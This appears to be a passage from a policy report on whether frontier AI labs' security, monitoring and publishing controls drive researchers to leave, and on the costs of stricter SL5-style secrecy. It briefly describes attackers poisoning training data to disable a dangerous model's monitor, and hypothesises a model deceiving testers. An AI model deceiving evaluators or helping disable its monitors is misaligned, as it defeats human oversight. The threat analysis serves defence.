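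Korbak and colleagues had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or give outside evaluators much less access. OpenAI has not ended that work, since METR is among the four assessors it chose six weeks later. Whether evaluators have much less access is harder to judge. Altman had promised them ongoing access like an employee's in September, and how close OpenAI has come to that depends on how much the agreed scope of each assessment leaves out.

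## Have prominent researchers left because controls were tightened?

No public report up to early December 2026 shows that a named researcher resigned from a frontier lab because of access controls or staff monitoring. Two researchers have said that limits on publishing contributed to their decisions to leave, and sources have said the same of a third. There is no sign that any of the three blamed measures against theft.

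### What would count as evidence

To blame a control for a resignation, there should first be evidence that the person left after the lab introduced it, or at least after hearing that it was coming. The control must also have applied to their work, since an embargo on generative AI papers gives a robotics researcher little reason to leave. There also has to be a statement connecting the two, ideally from the person who left, or else in a document such as a farewell message. Finally, the control has to explain the resignation better than alternatives such as a rival's offer or a disagreement over strategy.

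The stated reason is the most informative of these, but people who resign may want to stay on good terms or make a political point, and few announce that they left for money. Their next job is a useful check, since someone who complains about publishing limits and then joins a lab with the same limits probably had another reason for leaving. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 don't count, because they did not choose to leave.

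| Researcher | Left | What the lab had tightened | Did it apply to them? | Did they give it as a reason? | Rival reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Carlini | DeepMind, March 2025 | Approval of papers | Yes | Yes, the main one | A merger; a chance to influence Anthropic's models |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | Security; review of publications | Yes | Yes, the publishing limits, among several reasons | Independence; lack of time; work largely done |
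| Tom Cunningham | OpenAI, September 2025 | Security; reportedly, limits on economic research | Reportedly | Reportedly, the publishing limits | Disagreement about his team's purpose |
| Jerry Tworek | OpenAI, January 2026 | Access to projects | Probably | No | Too few resources for his research |
| Noam Shazeer | DeepMind, June 2026 | Publishing rules | Probably | He gave no public reason | Bureaucracy; stock in OpenAI |
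| John Jumper | DeepMind, June 2026 | Publishing rules | Perhaps | He gave no public reason | Scientific opportunities; stock in Anthropic |
| Alex Turner | DeepMind, by July 2026 | Publishing rules | Perhaps | No | A military contract; immigration enforcement |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Access to weights and customer data | Unknown | No | Fear that labs are developing AI irresponsibly |

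All eight researchers left after their lab had tightened some of its controls, so the dates alone don't show whether the controls were the reason. Carlini blamed the rules, but Coxon gave an unrelated reason.

### Three departures over publishing

Carlini, who studies how attackers can exploit machine-learning models, is the clearest case. He left for Anthropic after seven years at Google. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) writes that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" over several years, until he felt unable to do the work he thought most important. He had kept publishing only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say", so the number of papers he published would not have revealed the problem.

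Carlini wanted scientists to share research on security flaws by default and to write it up without legalistic hedging. He says DeepMind's leadership disagreed, and he lists the merger of Google Brain, the research group he had joined in 2018, into DeepMind among the changes that mattered. His account suggests managers worried more about the company's reputation than about theft, as with the papers that made Gemini look bad. But he kept the details of his internal complaints private, so some of the objections he met may have concerned secrets.

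Carlini's next job supports his explanation that he left over limits on publishing. He had considered founding a non-profit and, briefly, a university post, either of which would presumably have let him publish more freely. He chose Anthropic mainly to influence how a lab builds its models, but also because it would let him publish on his own subject. He had received assurances about his research, which he admits another recruit might not get. He understood that Anthropic does not publish how it trains its best models, and two months after he announced the move, the company activated its ASL-3 protections, which include strict security.

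Brundage had spent more than six years at OpenAI, most recently advising on how ready the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he says that so many people reviewed the company's output, from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about, and that the constraints had "become too much". He also left because he lacked time for research, wanted to be less biased, and had already given executives and the board much of his advice. He found it hard to say which reason mattered most.

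He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication review policy, thought some limits were reasonable in a company, and encouraged others to work at OpenAI on safety and security. He would have had a reason to leave even if OpenAI had dropped every publishing limit, because readers distrust policy research from a company that may profit from the policy.

The evidence about Cunningham comes second-hand from eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises an investigation by WIRED. According to the article, he worked on OpenAI's economic research team and left after growing frustrated with limits on what he could publish. His farewell message reportedly described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. At least one other team member had also left in recent months. Anonymous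 sources said OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing bad economic news, such as job losses.

OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work. Jason Kwon, its strategy chief, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects but, as the leading company in AI, had to "take agency for the outcomes". Neither reply settles whether managers blocked particular papers, and a team can grow while its members lose freedom to publish. METR's page *Tom Cunningham* lists him among the evaluator's technical staff, which is consistent with his wanting more independence. Any limits he faced at OpenAI were probably not meant to protect training methods, because a forecast of job losses need not reveal those methods.

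### Departures with other causes

Tworek, a vice president of research, had led OpenAI's work on reasoning. OpenAI developed o1 in a tent, so he had probably worked under some of the company's strictest access rules. He said he left because OpenAI had become too focused on measures such as user growth to allow risky fundamental research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. He wanted to study how models could keep learning without forgetting what they already knew. Executives repeatedly refused him more resources, which led to a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to a Financial Times report summarised by American Bazaar.

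Tworek did run into a permission system, but it controlled computing power rather than security. OpenAI's researchers had to apply to top executives for computing credits. Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that people working outside language models were increasingly refused, or given too little computing power to test their ideas. A former employee who complains of needing approval for everything may therefore mean access to chips rather than access to secrets. Another departure that January had a different cause. Andrea Vallone joined Anthropic after OpenAI gave her what American Bazaar calls an "impossible" task, protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT.

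DeepMind lost Shazeer to OpenAI and Jumper to Anthropic within days of each other. Neither had publicly explained the move when Kahn (2026) considered possible motives in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*. Both could expect large gains if their new employers went public, but Kahn doubted that money was the main reason, since they were already very well paid. He had interviewed Jumper, a Nobel laureate, several times and thought he must have seen better scientific opportunities at Anthropic, which was planning more work in biology. Shazeer had left Google once before, frustrated that it was slow to commercialise a chatbot he had helped build, and current and former staff still described the company as bureaucratic.

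DeepMind's embargo probably applied to Shazeer, who works on generative AI, but less obviously to Jumper's work on proteins. OpenAI publishes little about its own training methods, so it would be a strange choice for Shazeer if his main complaint was secrecy.

Turner, a safety researcher, objected to what Google was doing with its technology. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes a campaign inside the company against its support for immigration enforcement and then against a Pentagon contract. He asked many senior people for help, and nearly all declined. Kanchwala (2026), in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, adds that Turner thought the deal lacked safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and that about 600 Google employees had reportedly opposed it. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, also resigned in March 2026 over how the company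 had handled its own Pentagon deal, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026).

Coxon left Anthropic after three years. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he believed the company and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly. Anthropic had started cutting standing access to its most sensitive systems about five months before he left. There is no evidence that Coxon disliked a particular security rule, although someone who wants AI companies to be more careful still could.

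The departures of OpenAI's safety researchers are the clearest example of why timing alone doesn't show that tighter security made people leave. The company began tightening security in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned that April, told Fortune (2024) that the number of people working on the safety of AGI had fallen that year from about 30 to about 16. He described people "individually giving up" as the company shifted its focus to products. Jan Leike, who had led a team working on how to control superintelligent AI, said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Nolan (2025) reported in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* that Steven Adler, who left late in 2024, called the race to build AGI a "very risky gamble". None of the three mentioned the new security measures in these explanations.

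The same coincidence occurred in October 2026, when David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public three days after staff found the audio recorder in the conference room. But he complained that OpenAI was not showing "the level of care" that AI needs, according to a Business Insider post reproduced by LampLighter (2026) in *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*.

The reasons researchers leave to found companies are harder to classify, because founders gain money and control as well as the freedom to decide what to publish. David Silver left DeepMind after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence, which investors soon valued at $5.1 billion. Jeff Dean, who had told staff about Google's 2023 limit on publishing, left in August 2026 to start a company with several other researchers. Alphabet invested in it, so he seems to have left on good terms, according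 to The Week's *Google* (2026).

### Why some researchers always leave after a new rule

A lab with 1,000 researchers and annual turnover of 15 per cent loses 150 people a year, or about 12 a month. If it installs fingerprint scanners on 1 March, a journalist could find about 12 researchers who left by the end of the month, even if none of them left because of the scanners.

The same is true of famous researchers. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 are well known and, like everyone else, each has an 85 per cent chance of staying a full year. Twenty people over a quarter of a year make five person-years, so the chance that at least one of them leaves in the three months after any given date is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56 per cent. If three such labs each introduce a rule, there is a 91 per cent chance that at least one of the labs will lose a famous researcher within three months of its rule.

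This assumes that people decide independently, which they often don't. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* points out that a major departure can prompt others. Soon after Jumper announced his move to Anthropic, two of his AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed him. Three resignations in one summer may therefore have a single cause, and they are weaker evidence against a new rule than three unrelated ones.

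Even a real effect would be hard to see at first. If the scanners raised annual attrition from 15 to 18 per cent, the lab would lose 15 people a month instead of 12 or 13, and the monthly number often varies by three or four by chance. The difference would start to stand out after a year, with 180 departures instead of 150, but by then the lab would probably also have changed its pay, managers or plans, any of which could explain the increase.

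Ordinary turnover can look dramatic over a longer period. Nolan reports that the team behind AlphaFold2 has "suffered heavy losses", because 13 of the 29 named authors on its 2021 paper have left DeepMind. Over five years, that is about 11 per cent a year, less than the invented lab loses without any new rule.

### How many people each lab keeps

The best-known comparison of labs comes from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and tracks careers through public data. SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may not update, to calculate how many employees were still at each company two years after joining. The figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

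| Company | Still there after two years | Equivalent attrition per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta (whole company) | 64% | 20% |

The last column is the steady yearly loss that would produce the same result. At 20 per cent a year, for example, 64 per cent of staff (0.8 × 0.8) remain after two years. The rates cover all employees, not just researchers. SignalFire used all of Meta because LinkedIn does not list Meta's AI division separately. Meta's rate also includes about 21,000 people it laid off in 2022 and 2023.

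The figures also cover too early a period to show much about the effects of tighter security. Someone who joined OpenAI in 2021 completed two years there in 2023, before the company began tightening its controls. The figures are better evidence of how the labs differed before then.

SignalFire (2026) did not update the rates for individual labs, but it found attrition of about 9 per cent among engineers at 12 large technology companies, including Alphabet and Meta. This figure is not directly comparable with the table, because it includes engineers who have stayed for a decade, whereas the table covers people in their first two years, when many discover that a job doesn't suit them. But it suggests that even a lab with popular rules should expect to lose roughly one engineer in eleven each year.

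Newer figures on the labs themselves come from Zeki Data, which used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. It calculated how many people each lab hired for every one who left. In 2025 the ratio was 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. At DeepMind it fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

These ratios depend heavily on how fast a lab is growing. Zeki found that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had grown by about 152 per cent a year, and DeepMind's by 27 per cent. Suppose two labs each start with 1,000 people and lose 100 in a year, so that staff are equally likely to leave either one. To grow by 152 per cent, a lab must hire 1,620 people, or about 16 for each departure. To grow by 27 per cent, it must hire 370, or 3.7 for each departure.

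The estimates also vary between data firms. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are growing their engineering teams only two to three times as fast as they lose people. SignalFire and Zeki count different jobs over different periods, but the gap between their estimates is large enough to be a reason not to rely heavily on either.

### Did DeepMind's publishing rules drive people out?

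Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that DeepMind's decline coincided with its stricter publishing rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made the lab less attractive. This is the closest thing to statistical evidence that a control made researchers leave.

The fall in Zeki's ratio of hires to departures is weak evidence that tighter controls drove researchers away, because the published figures give only the start and end of the decline. If the ratio had mostly fallen by the end of 2024, the stricter rules reported in April 2025 could hardly have caused it. Google also merged Brain into DeepMind in the second quarter of 2023, which would have made that quarter's ratio unusually high unless Zeki excluded the people who transferred. The ratio can also fall without any extra resignations. If 100 people left in each quarter, a drop in hiring from 1,200 to 200 people would produce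 the same decline.

One detail, the mix of specialists who left DeepMind, does fit the publishing explanation. The embargo applies to generative AI, so if it drove people out, DeepMind should have lost more of its specialists in that field than in others. Over 12 months, 19.2 per cent of those who left specialised in language models and in systems that combine text with images or sound, compared with 15.6 per cent of those who joined. DeepMind was meanwhile growing stronger in robotics and in machine learning for science. But competitors pay the most for people who can build language models, so poaching would produce the same pattern.

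Three current and two former DeepMind employees gave Nolan several reasons for the departures, including cash-heavy offers, low morale, frustration at Google's position in the AI race and pre-IPO stock in OpenAI and Anthropic. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". A researcher moved from open-ended science to Gemini would probably publish less even if DeepMind had never changed its publishing rules, so the effect of the rules is hard to separate from the effect of the change in work.

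### Do stricter labs lose more people?

The few figures available don't suggest so. Of the four companies in SignalFire's 2025 comparison, Anthropic, which keeps its training methods secret, had the highest retention, and Meta, which was giving away its model weights, had the lowest. But nobody has measured how strict each lab is, and four companies are far too few to separate the effect of strictness from that of their other differences.

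SignalFire compared more than 20 technology companies and found that those that contributed more to open-source software kept engineers for slightly less time, with a correlation of −0.27. With so few companies, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.64 to 0.20, so the result is consistent with no relationship. The comparison also left out the AI labs, which were too young to have long-term data, and a company that shares software may still keep its research secret. SignalFire also found that companies active in open source attracted stronger engineers, so openness might affect who joins more than who stays.

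Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to make the opposite move, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic, according to SignalFire's 2025 report. Some of this difference may only reflect the labs' sizes. If 3 per cent of each lab's engineers moved to the other every year, a lab with 3,000 engineers would lose 90 to a lab with 1,000 and gain 30. SignalFire accepts that DeepMind's larger, longer-serving staff explains part of the difference, and credits the rest partly to the autonomy that Anthropic gives researchers. A lab can offer this autonomy and still protect its weights strictly, since researchers can choose their projects without being able to copy the model.

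Stock can also hide the effect of unpopular rules. Suppose a researcher receives stock worth $2 million that vests evenly over four years. A researcher who leaves after two years gives up half of it, which is worth $1 million if the company's value hasn't changed and $5 million if it has risen fivefold. A fast-growing lab can therefore annoy its staff and still keep most of them for a while. When a lab lists on the stock market and employees can sell their shares, more of them may leave, and observers could easily blame the departures on a security rule introduced that month.

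Google and Meta have offered AI researchers large stock awards that vest unusually quickly, sometimes within months, according to Fortune (2026). These awards help recruit people but retain them for less time. Fortune (2025) also mentions strict noncompete agreements. British courts sometimes enforce these, unlike California's, so DeepMind may keep some of its London staff partly because they could not start a job at a competitor straight away.

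Some researchers leave despite very high pay. Andrew Tulloch decided to leave Meta less than a year after joining on a package reportedly worth as much as $1.5 billion, and an Anthropic scientist left before his stock vested, according to Ynetnews' *Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI shaken by billion-dollar pay, exits and fears*. Belief in a company's aims also matters. People who join Anthropic because they think AI is dangerous may see strict security as part of the job. If so, its high retention tells us little about how researchers elsewhere would react to the same rules. But Anthropic's Dario Amodei has reportedly worried that new recruits are coming for the money and not the mission, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

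Axios's list of what leading researchers say they care about includes computing power, influence over what the company builds and the freedom to pursue their own technical approach, but not access controls or monitoring. Tighter controls also don't seem to have kept everyone away from OpenAI. Lilian Weng, who had left the company and co-founded Thinking Machines, was reportedly rejoining OpenAI in 2026, well after it introduced information tenting and fingerprint scanners. She said that being a co-founder had harmed her health and that she wanted a more focused job.

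### People who stay quiet, and people who never apply

Some researchers may have left over security without saying so. Labs usually keep the details of their security confidential, so someone who resigned over searches of personal phones might be unable to explain why. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI also risked losing their vested equity if they criticised the company. Kokotajlo left without signing the agreement that imposed this condition. The public explanations for that year's early departures therefore come disproportionately from people willing to risk the money, and others who left may have had different reasons.

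Others may dislike the rules but stay. Carlini called it a "huge privilege" to dictate the terms of his own employment. A junior researcher with one job offer, or someone whose visa depends on an employer, cannot do that as easily. A lab may also pay people more to put up with the rules. If it tightened its controls, senior researchers started to look elsewhere, and it raised their pay by $200,000 each to keep them, attrition would not change. The cost of the controls would appear only in the salary budget, where it would look like the result of competition for talent.

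The people who never apply are the hardest to count. SignalFire reports that 95 per cent of Anthropic's job offers are accepted, but this figure excludes anyone who decided against applying. Suppose a lab normally gets 2,000 applications for 100 jobs, and a new publishing ban deters a tenth of those applicants. The lab would still have 1,800 to choose from and would fill every post, so its attrition and headcount would look the same. The loss could still matter if the 200 included many of the best candidates, as Sauermann and Roach's surveys suggest they might. A lab could investigate by asking people who turned down its recruiters, though few would have much reason to reply.

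## Can labs become more secure while losing less openness?

The controls labs have adopted so far are mild compared with what some people think they will need. If a foreign state is likely to steal the most capable models, much stricter secrecy could be worth the loss of some good researchers. How much a lab loses also depends on what it keeps secret and from whom.

### The case for severe secrecy

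Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, argued for severe secrecy that June in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects advanced AI to determine which countries are militarily strongest. He most fears the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, because China could immediately use it to speed up its own research. He argues that the United States could spend an extra six months making its systems safe if it led by a year or two, but not if it led by only a month or two.

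Aschenbrenner thinks labs need to protect their methods years before they need to protect their weights, because the methods they were discovering in 2024 would go into every later model. He estimates that getting such methods could help China as much as having ten to a hundred times more computing power. He also thinks labs can keep them secret, because perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need the details of any one breakthrough. He points out that trading firms keep secrets that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour.

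He wants researchers to work in sealed facilities like those governments use for classified material, under constant monitoring and with much less freedom to leave. A second person would have to approve any code before it is run. He doubts that companies could manage this without the government, which can vet people more deeply and threaten leakers with prison. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national programme to reach SL5 that includes personnel security.

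Such measures might slow American labs down. Aschenbrenner argues that keeping 90 per cent of the country's rate of progress is better than having everything stolen, but this compares perfect secrecy with none. Suppose a lab would make 100 units of progress in a year and half of it would leak, leaving a lead of 50. If strict security slowed the lab by 10 per cent, the lead would grow as long as less than 44 per cent leaked. If it slowed the lab by 40 per cent, leaks would have to fall below 17 per cent. If only 5 per cent would have leaked anyway, a 10 per cent slowdown would shrink the lead even if nothing leaked. Neither the slowdown nor the leakage is known, and this calculation leaves out the harm that terrorists could do with a stolen model, which doesn't depend on who is ahead.

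Aschenbrenner accepts that a single lab might lose business by slowing down, and concludes that all labs should do it. That probably requires regulation. RAND has warned that overly strict security rules could limit innovation, shut out small firms and harm American competitiveness. Aschenbrenner argues that labs can adapt gradually if they start early, whereas a sudden government crackdown later would slow them more.

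Aschenbrenner also predicted that labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, and no such leak has become public, though a successful theft might never come to light. China's DeepSeek produced competitive models with far less computing power, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute partly to better methods, including distillation. If competitors can catch up without stealing a lab's secrets, secrecy protects a smaller lead than he supposes.

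### What secrecy could do to safety research

In *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a member of Apollo Research's staff, writing in a personal capacity, expects strict security to slow research on making models more capable, but thinks safety research may suffer more. Most promising safety work consists of testing how the most capable available model responds, and many people need wide access to do this, which strict security takes away. Milder access controls already cause delays and lost discussion. Under strict security, researchers might also be unable to take much data out of an experiment, in case it revealed something about the weights.

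Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find out what a lab is doing. Models that labs use only internally already get little or no outside scrutiny, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The surveys of young scientists described earlier suggest that a publishing ban could also deter some of the strongest recruits.

The Apollo researcher still supports strict security, calling its drawbacks "a minimal price to pay" for a company whose technology could cause extreme harm. If a lab cannot prevent the theft of its model, its safety research may protect only its own copy, because a thief can remove the safeguards from the stolen one.

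People who worry about secrecy can reply that labs face sabotage as well as theft. A network that lets almost nothing out must still take in huge amounts of training data. The Apollo researcher warns that an attacker could plant examples in that data to disable the system that monitors a dangerous model, and thinks this could be much easier than stealing the weights. Strict compartments might make such sabotage harder to notice, because fewer people would see both the data and the model's odd behaviour. Compartments would also make it easier for managers to ignore a bad test result.

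The two sides may partly have different models in mind. Thiergart and colleagues designed their draft SL5 standard mainly for labs that are close to fully automating AI research, and a lab could prepare for it without imposing it on researchers working with weaker models. This would not satisfy Aschenbrenner, who wants current methods protected because future models will use them.

### Guarding weights and sharing findings

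A lab might avoid some of the conflict between security and openness by protecting its weights very strictly and being more open about what it learns. Most staff can work normally while a lab isolates its weights, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting methods to interfere more with daily work. Their framework allows this compromise, though they do not recommend it and take no position on which methods labs should share. They note that weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, so protecting the weights protects some ideas as well.

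If Aschenbrenner is right about the value of methods, however, this protects the wrong thing. A lab could keep a model secure until it was out of date a year later, while a rival used the lab's methods to build a better one.

Labs can share many findings without revealing their methods. For example, a lab can report that its model deceived testers in three trials out of a hundred without explaining how it trained the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some methods give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, and only the longer-lasting ones seem worth much disruption to protect. Even Aschenbrenner accepts that more people need to know the general idea behind a breakthrough than its details.

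This works less well when the finding is itself a method. For example, a safety paper might show that a little extra training brings out a model's ability to help make weapons. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out techniques applied after the main training as a possible danger because they are cheap enough for a small team to use on a public model.

### What SL5 would ask of staff

Thiergart and colleagues propose assigning every job at a lab to one of five sensitivity levels. All staff would fill in a background questionnaire modelled on the US government's security clearance form. The lab would rescreen staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

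| Sensitivity level | Checks and monitoring | What staff must accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Criminal-record checks and account audits | A confidentiality agreement and monitoring |
| 3 | Closer monitoring | Also reporting foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Also interviews with the employee and referees | Also giving notice of travel and needing a second person's authorisation |
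| 5 | Intensive monitoring of work in restricted compartments | Also special rules for custodians of the weights and restrictions after leaving |

The physical arrangements may be harder to live with. Everyone using the SL5 network would work in shielded rooms with no wireless devices and no windows unless safety codes required them. Nobody could connect from home. Similar government facilities ban phones, cameras and even fitness trackers in some zones, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*.

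Only people at level 5 could enter these rooms without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times. Suppose 300 researchers share a facility and 30 of them are at level 5. If each of the 30 can escort four people, only 120 of the other 270 can be inside at once, and the escorts will get little research done. The lab would probably have to keep most research off the network or raise many more researchers to level 5, which would subject them to the strictest monitoring and to restrictions after they leave the lab.

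The weights would sit in smaller "enclaves" within the network, where every program must pass tests and receive a digital signature before it runs. Researchers could not write and run code interactively there. This rule would cover both training and interpretability, where a researcher often tries something, looks at the result and changes one line. If testing and signing took four working hours, twelve consecutive attempts would take more than a week. Researchers could try out code more freely in the wider network, and AI models could run their own experiments there in confined environments. This would help preserve research speed, but it would do little for safety researchers who need to look inside the model.

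Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard, or whether the monitoring would be feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois. They also doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to keep out the best-resourced spies, with or without these rules. MATS's *Guy*, a profile of one of the draft's co-authors, describes work with frontier labs on mock SL5 data centres. If researchers did their normal work in one, labs could learn how much SL5 security slows research before committing to it.

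### Free discussion behind a fence at Los Alamos

The physicists who built the first atomic bombs also argued about secrecy and openness. In 1939 and 1940 Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear fission, so that Germany could not use it. Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld his measurements on graphite, which showed that graphite might work in a reactor. A German physicist then measured graphite wrongly, and his country's project turned to heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner cites this as a case for secrecy, but Fermi's silence helped only because the German measurement was wrong.

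By late 1942 Szilard was complaining about the secrecy rules inside the American project. They barred him from telling his old friend Edward Teller certain things, and he said this spoiled even their discussions of permitted subjects. He wanted to keep results from Germany but share them among the people building the bomb, so his position was consistent.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, preferred compartmentalization. *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* (Thorpe and Shapin, 2000) explains that he valued it for discipline as well as security, because it made scientists "stick to their knitting". He also planned to put the Los Alamos staff in uniform, but gave in when the physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher threatened not to join. Bacher's acceptance letter included his resignation, which would take effect on the day the army took over.

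Edward Condon, the associate director of Los Alamos, resigned in April 1943, citing excessive compartmentalization and security. No public resignation from an AI lab has been so clearly about security.

The following month Hans Bethe, another physicist, proposed a regular colloquium where scientists would hear about work across the laboratory. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director, disturbed Groves by describing the whole programme at the first session. They compromised by admitting staff with science degrees and excluding technicians. Groves also banned some details about other sites, including production schedules that Los Alamos needed.

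The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes the restrictions Oppenheimer accepted in return for free discussion inside Los Alamos. The site had guarded fences, and censors began reading personal letters in December 1943. Until autumn 1944, residents could leave the area only in emergencies. Inside, staff could see secret documents that would help them work better, and no rule governed conversation, though everyone was told to think before speaking.

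Many of the scientists later credited the colloquia with high morale and good coordination, though their memories may be too favorable. Ben Diven, quoted in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Innovation Through Teamwork*, recalled that these meetings had no compartments at all, despite Groves's bans. Victor Weisskopf said of a similar council that the feeling of knowing what was going on mattered even if it was an illusion.

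The bomb's success also doesn't show that openness was necessary. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) stresses that the scientists' work was one of many critical parts of the project, and most workers at other sites knew only what their jobs required. Los Alamos also had at least two Soviet spies, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall. Both worked on implosion, the method that set off the plutonium bomb, so compartmentalization could not have hidden the method from them, but it might have limited what else they learned.

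An AI lab could not easily copy this arrangement. Scientists at Los Alamos had no competitor offering them millions, and could expect the restrictions to ease when the war ended. A company can't confine its staff to a remote site or censor their letters, and competition between AI labs has no obvious end. The arrangement also depended on Oppenheimer. Thorpe and Shapin argue that his personal authority helped settle constant disputes about whether Los Alamos was a university or an army base. A lab without such a director would need clearer rules.

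The most important difference between Los Alamos and a frontier AI lab is that Los Alamos sold nothing to the public and had no outside safety evaluators. An AI lab that copied its free internal discussion would protect only one of the three senses of open research, and could still tell the public nothing about a dangerous model.

### Which rules cost the least openness?

A lab that guards its weights more tightly than its ideas can leave most conversations unrestricted. It may also need less construction, because Thiergart and colleagues would let the building standard depend on whether the lab is protecting only weights and encryption keys or methods as well. However, this gives a determined spy a better chance of getting the methods. The lab could reduce that risk by putting only the details of a few long-lasting methods in compartments.

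A sealed workplace with free discussion inside helps against hackers and eavesdroppers, but one spy on the staff can learn a great deal. Dividing the lab into compartments reduces that danger but also limits who can share ideas. A lab of 1,000 researchers has 499,500 pairs of people who might do so. Ten equal compartments would cut what each person can see by 90 per cent, but would also cut the number of pairs who can talk freely by 90 per cent, to 49,500. The lab loses less if it draws the boundaries around people who already work together. If 80 per cent of useful conversations happen within the compartments, it loses only the other 20 per cent. Those might include the most original ones, so a regular colloquium across compartments could still be worth some risk.

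Publication review can keep a valuable method out of a paper, but requiring several approvals may block far more papers than any one reviewer intends. If three reviewers each approve 80 per cent of papers independently, only 51 per cent get through. An appeal that reversed a third of the refusals would raise this to 67 per cent. A deadline would also help if silence counted as approval; otherwise a busy reviewer could block a paper by ignoring it. Reviewers should also have to state whether they fear theft, competition, misuse or embarrassment, which would soon show the lab how much of its secrecy is for security. The main risk is that a hurried reviewer approves a paper that reveals something important.

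Labs could review safety findings separately and more quickly, and publish them by default. Researchers would then have an incentive to call their work safety research, and managers to call an embarrassing result a trade secret, so someone outside the product teams should judge these claims. When a finding would reveal a secret method, the lab could repeat the experiment on a model whose weights are already public and publish that result instead, though it may not hold for the lab's more capable models.

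If labs agree monitoring rules with staff, monitoring may cause less resentment. Such agreement matters especially for staff who criticise the company. US government guidance included in Thiergart and colleagues' draft says that disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede some insider crimes, and it suggests using personnel records to focus monitoring. A researcher who keeps objecting to an unsafe release could fit that description. The rules could state that raising a safety concern never counts as a sign of risk, and that a lawyer must approve any search of a personal phone. A thief might pose as a critic to avoid attention, but the lab could still investigate suspicious downloads.

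With written permission to talk to evaluators, researchers wouldn't have to guess what the company allows. Los Alamos had a similar system for internal documents, in which group leaders could let someone see a particular piece of information and the library kept a list of who had access to what. An AI lab's written permission could name the evaluators, the subjects staff may discuss with them and the details to leave out.

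Labs should approve subjects that researchers may discuss, rather than individual messages. If each message needs approval, a manager can stop an awkward conversation by delaying a reply. Broad permission makes it more likely that someone will reveal a secret by mistake, so the lab would need to treat promptly reported honest mistakes differently from leaks. It would also need a quick way to add subjects, because the results evaluators most need to hear about may be ones nobody expected when the lab wrote the list.
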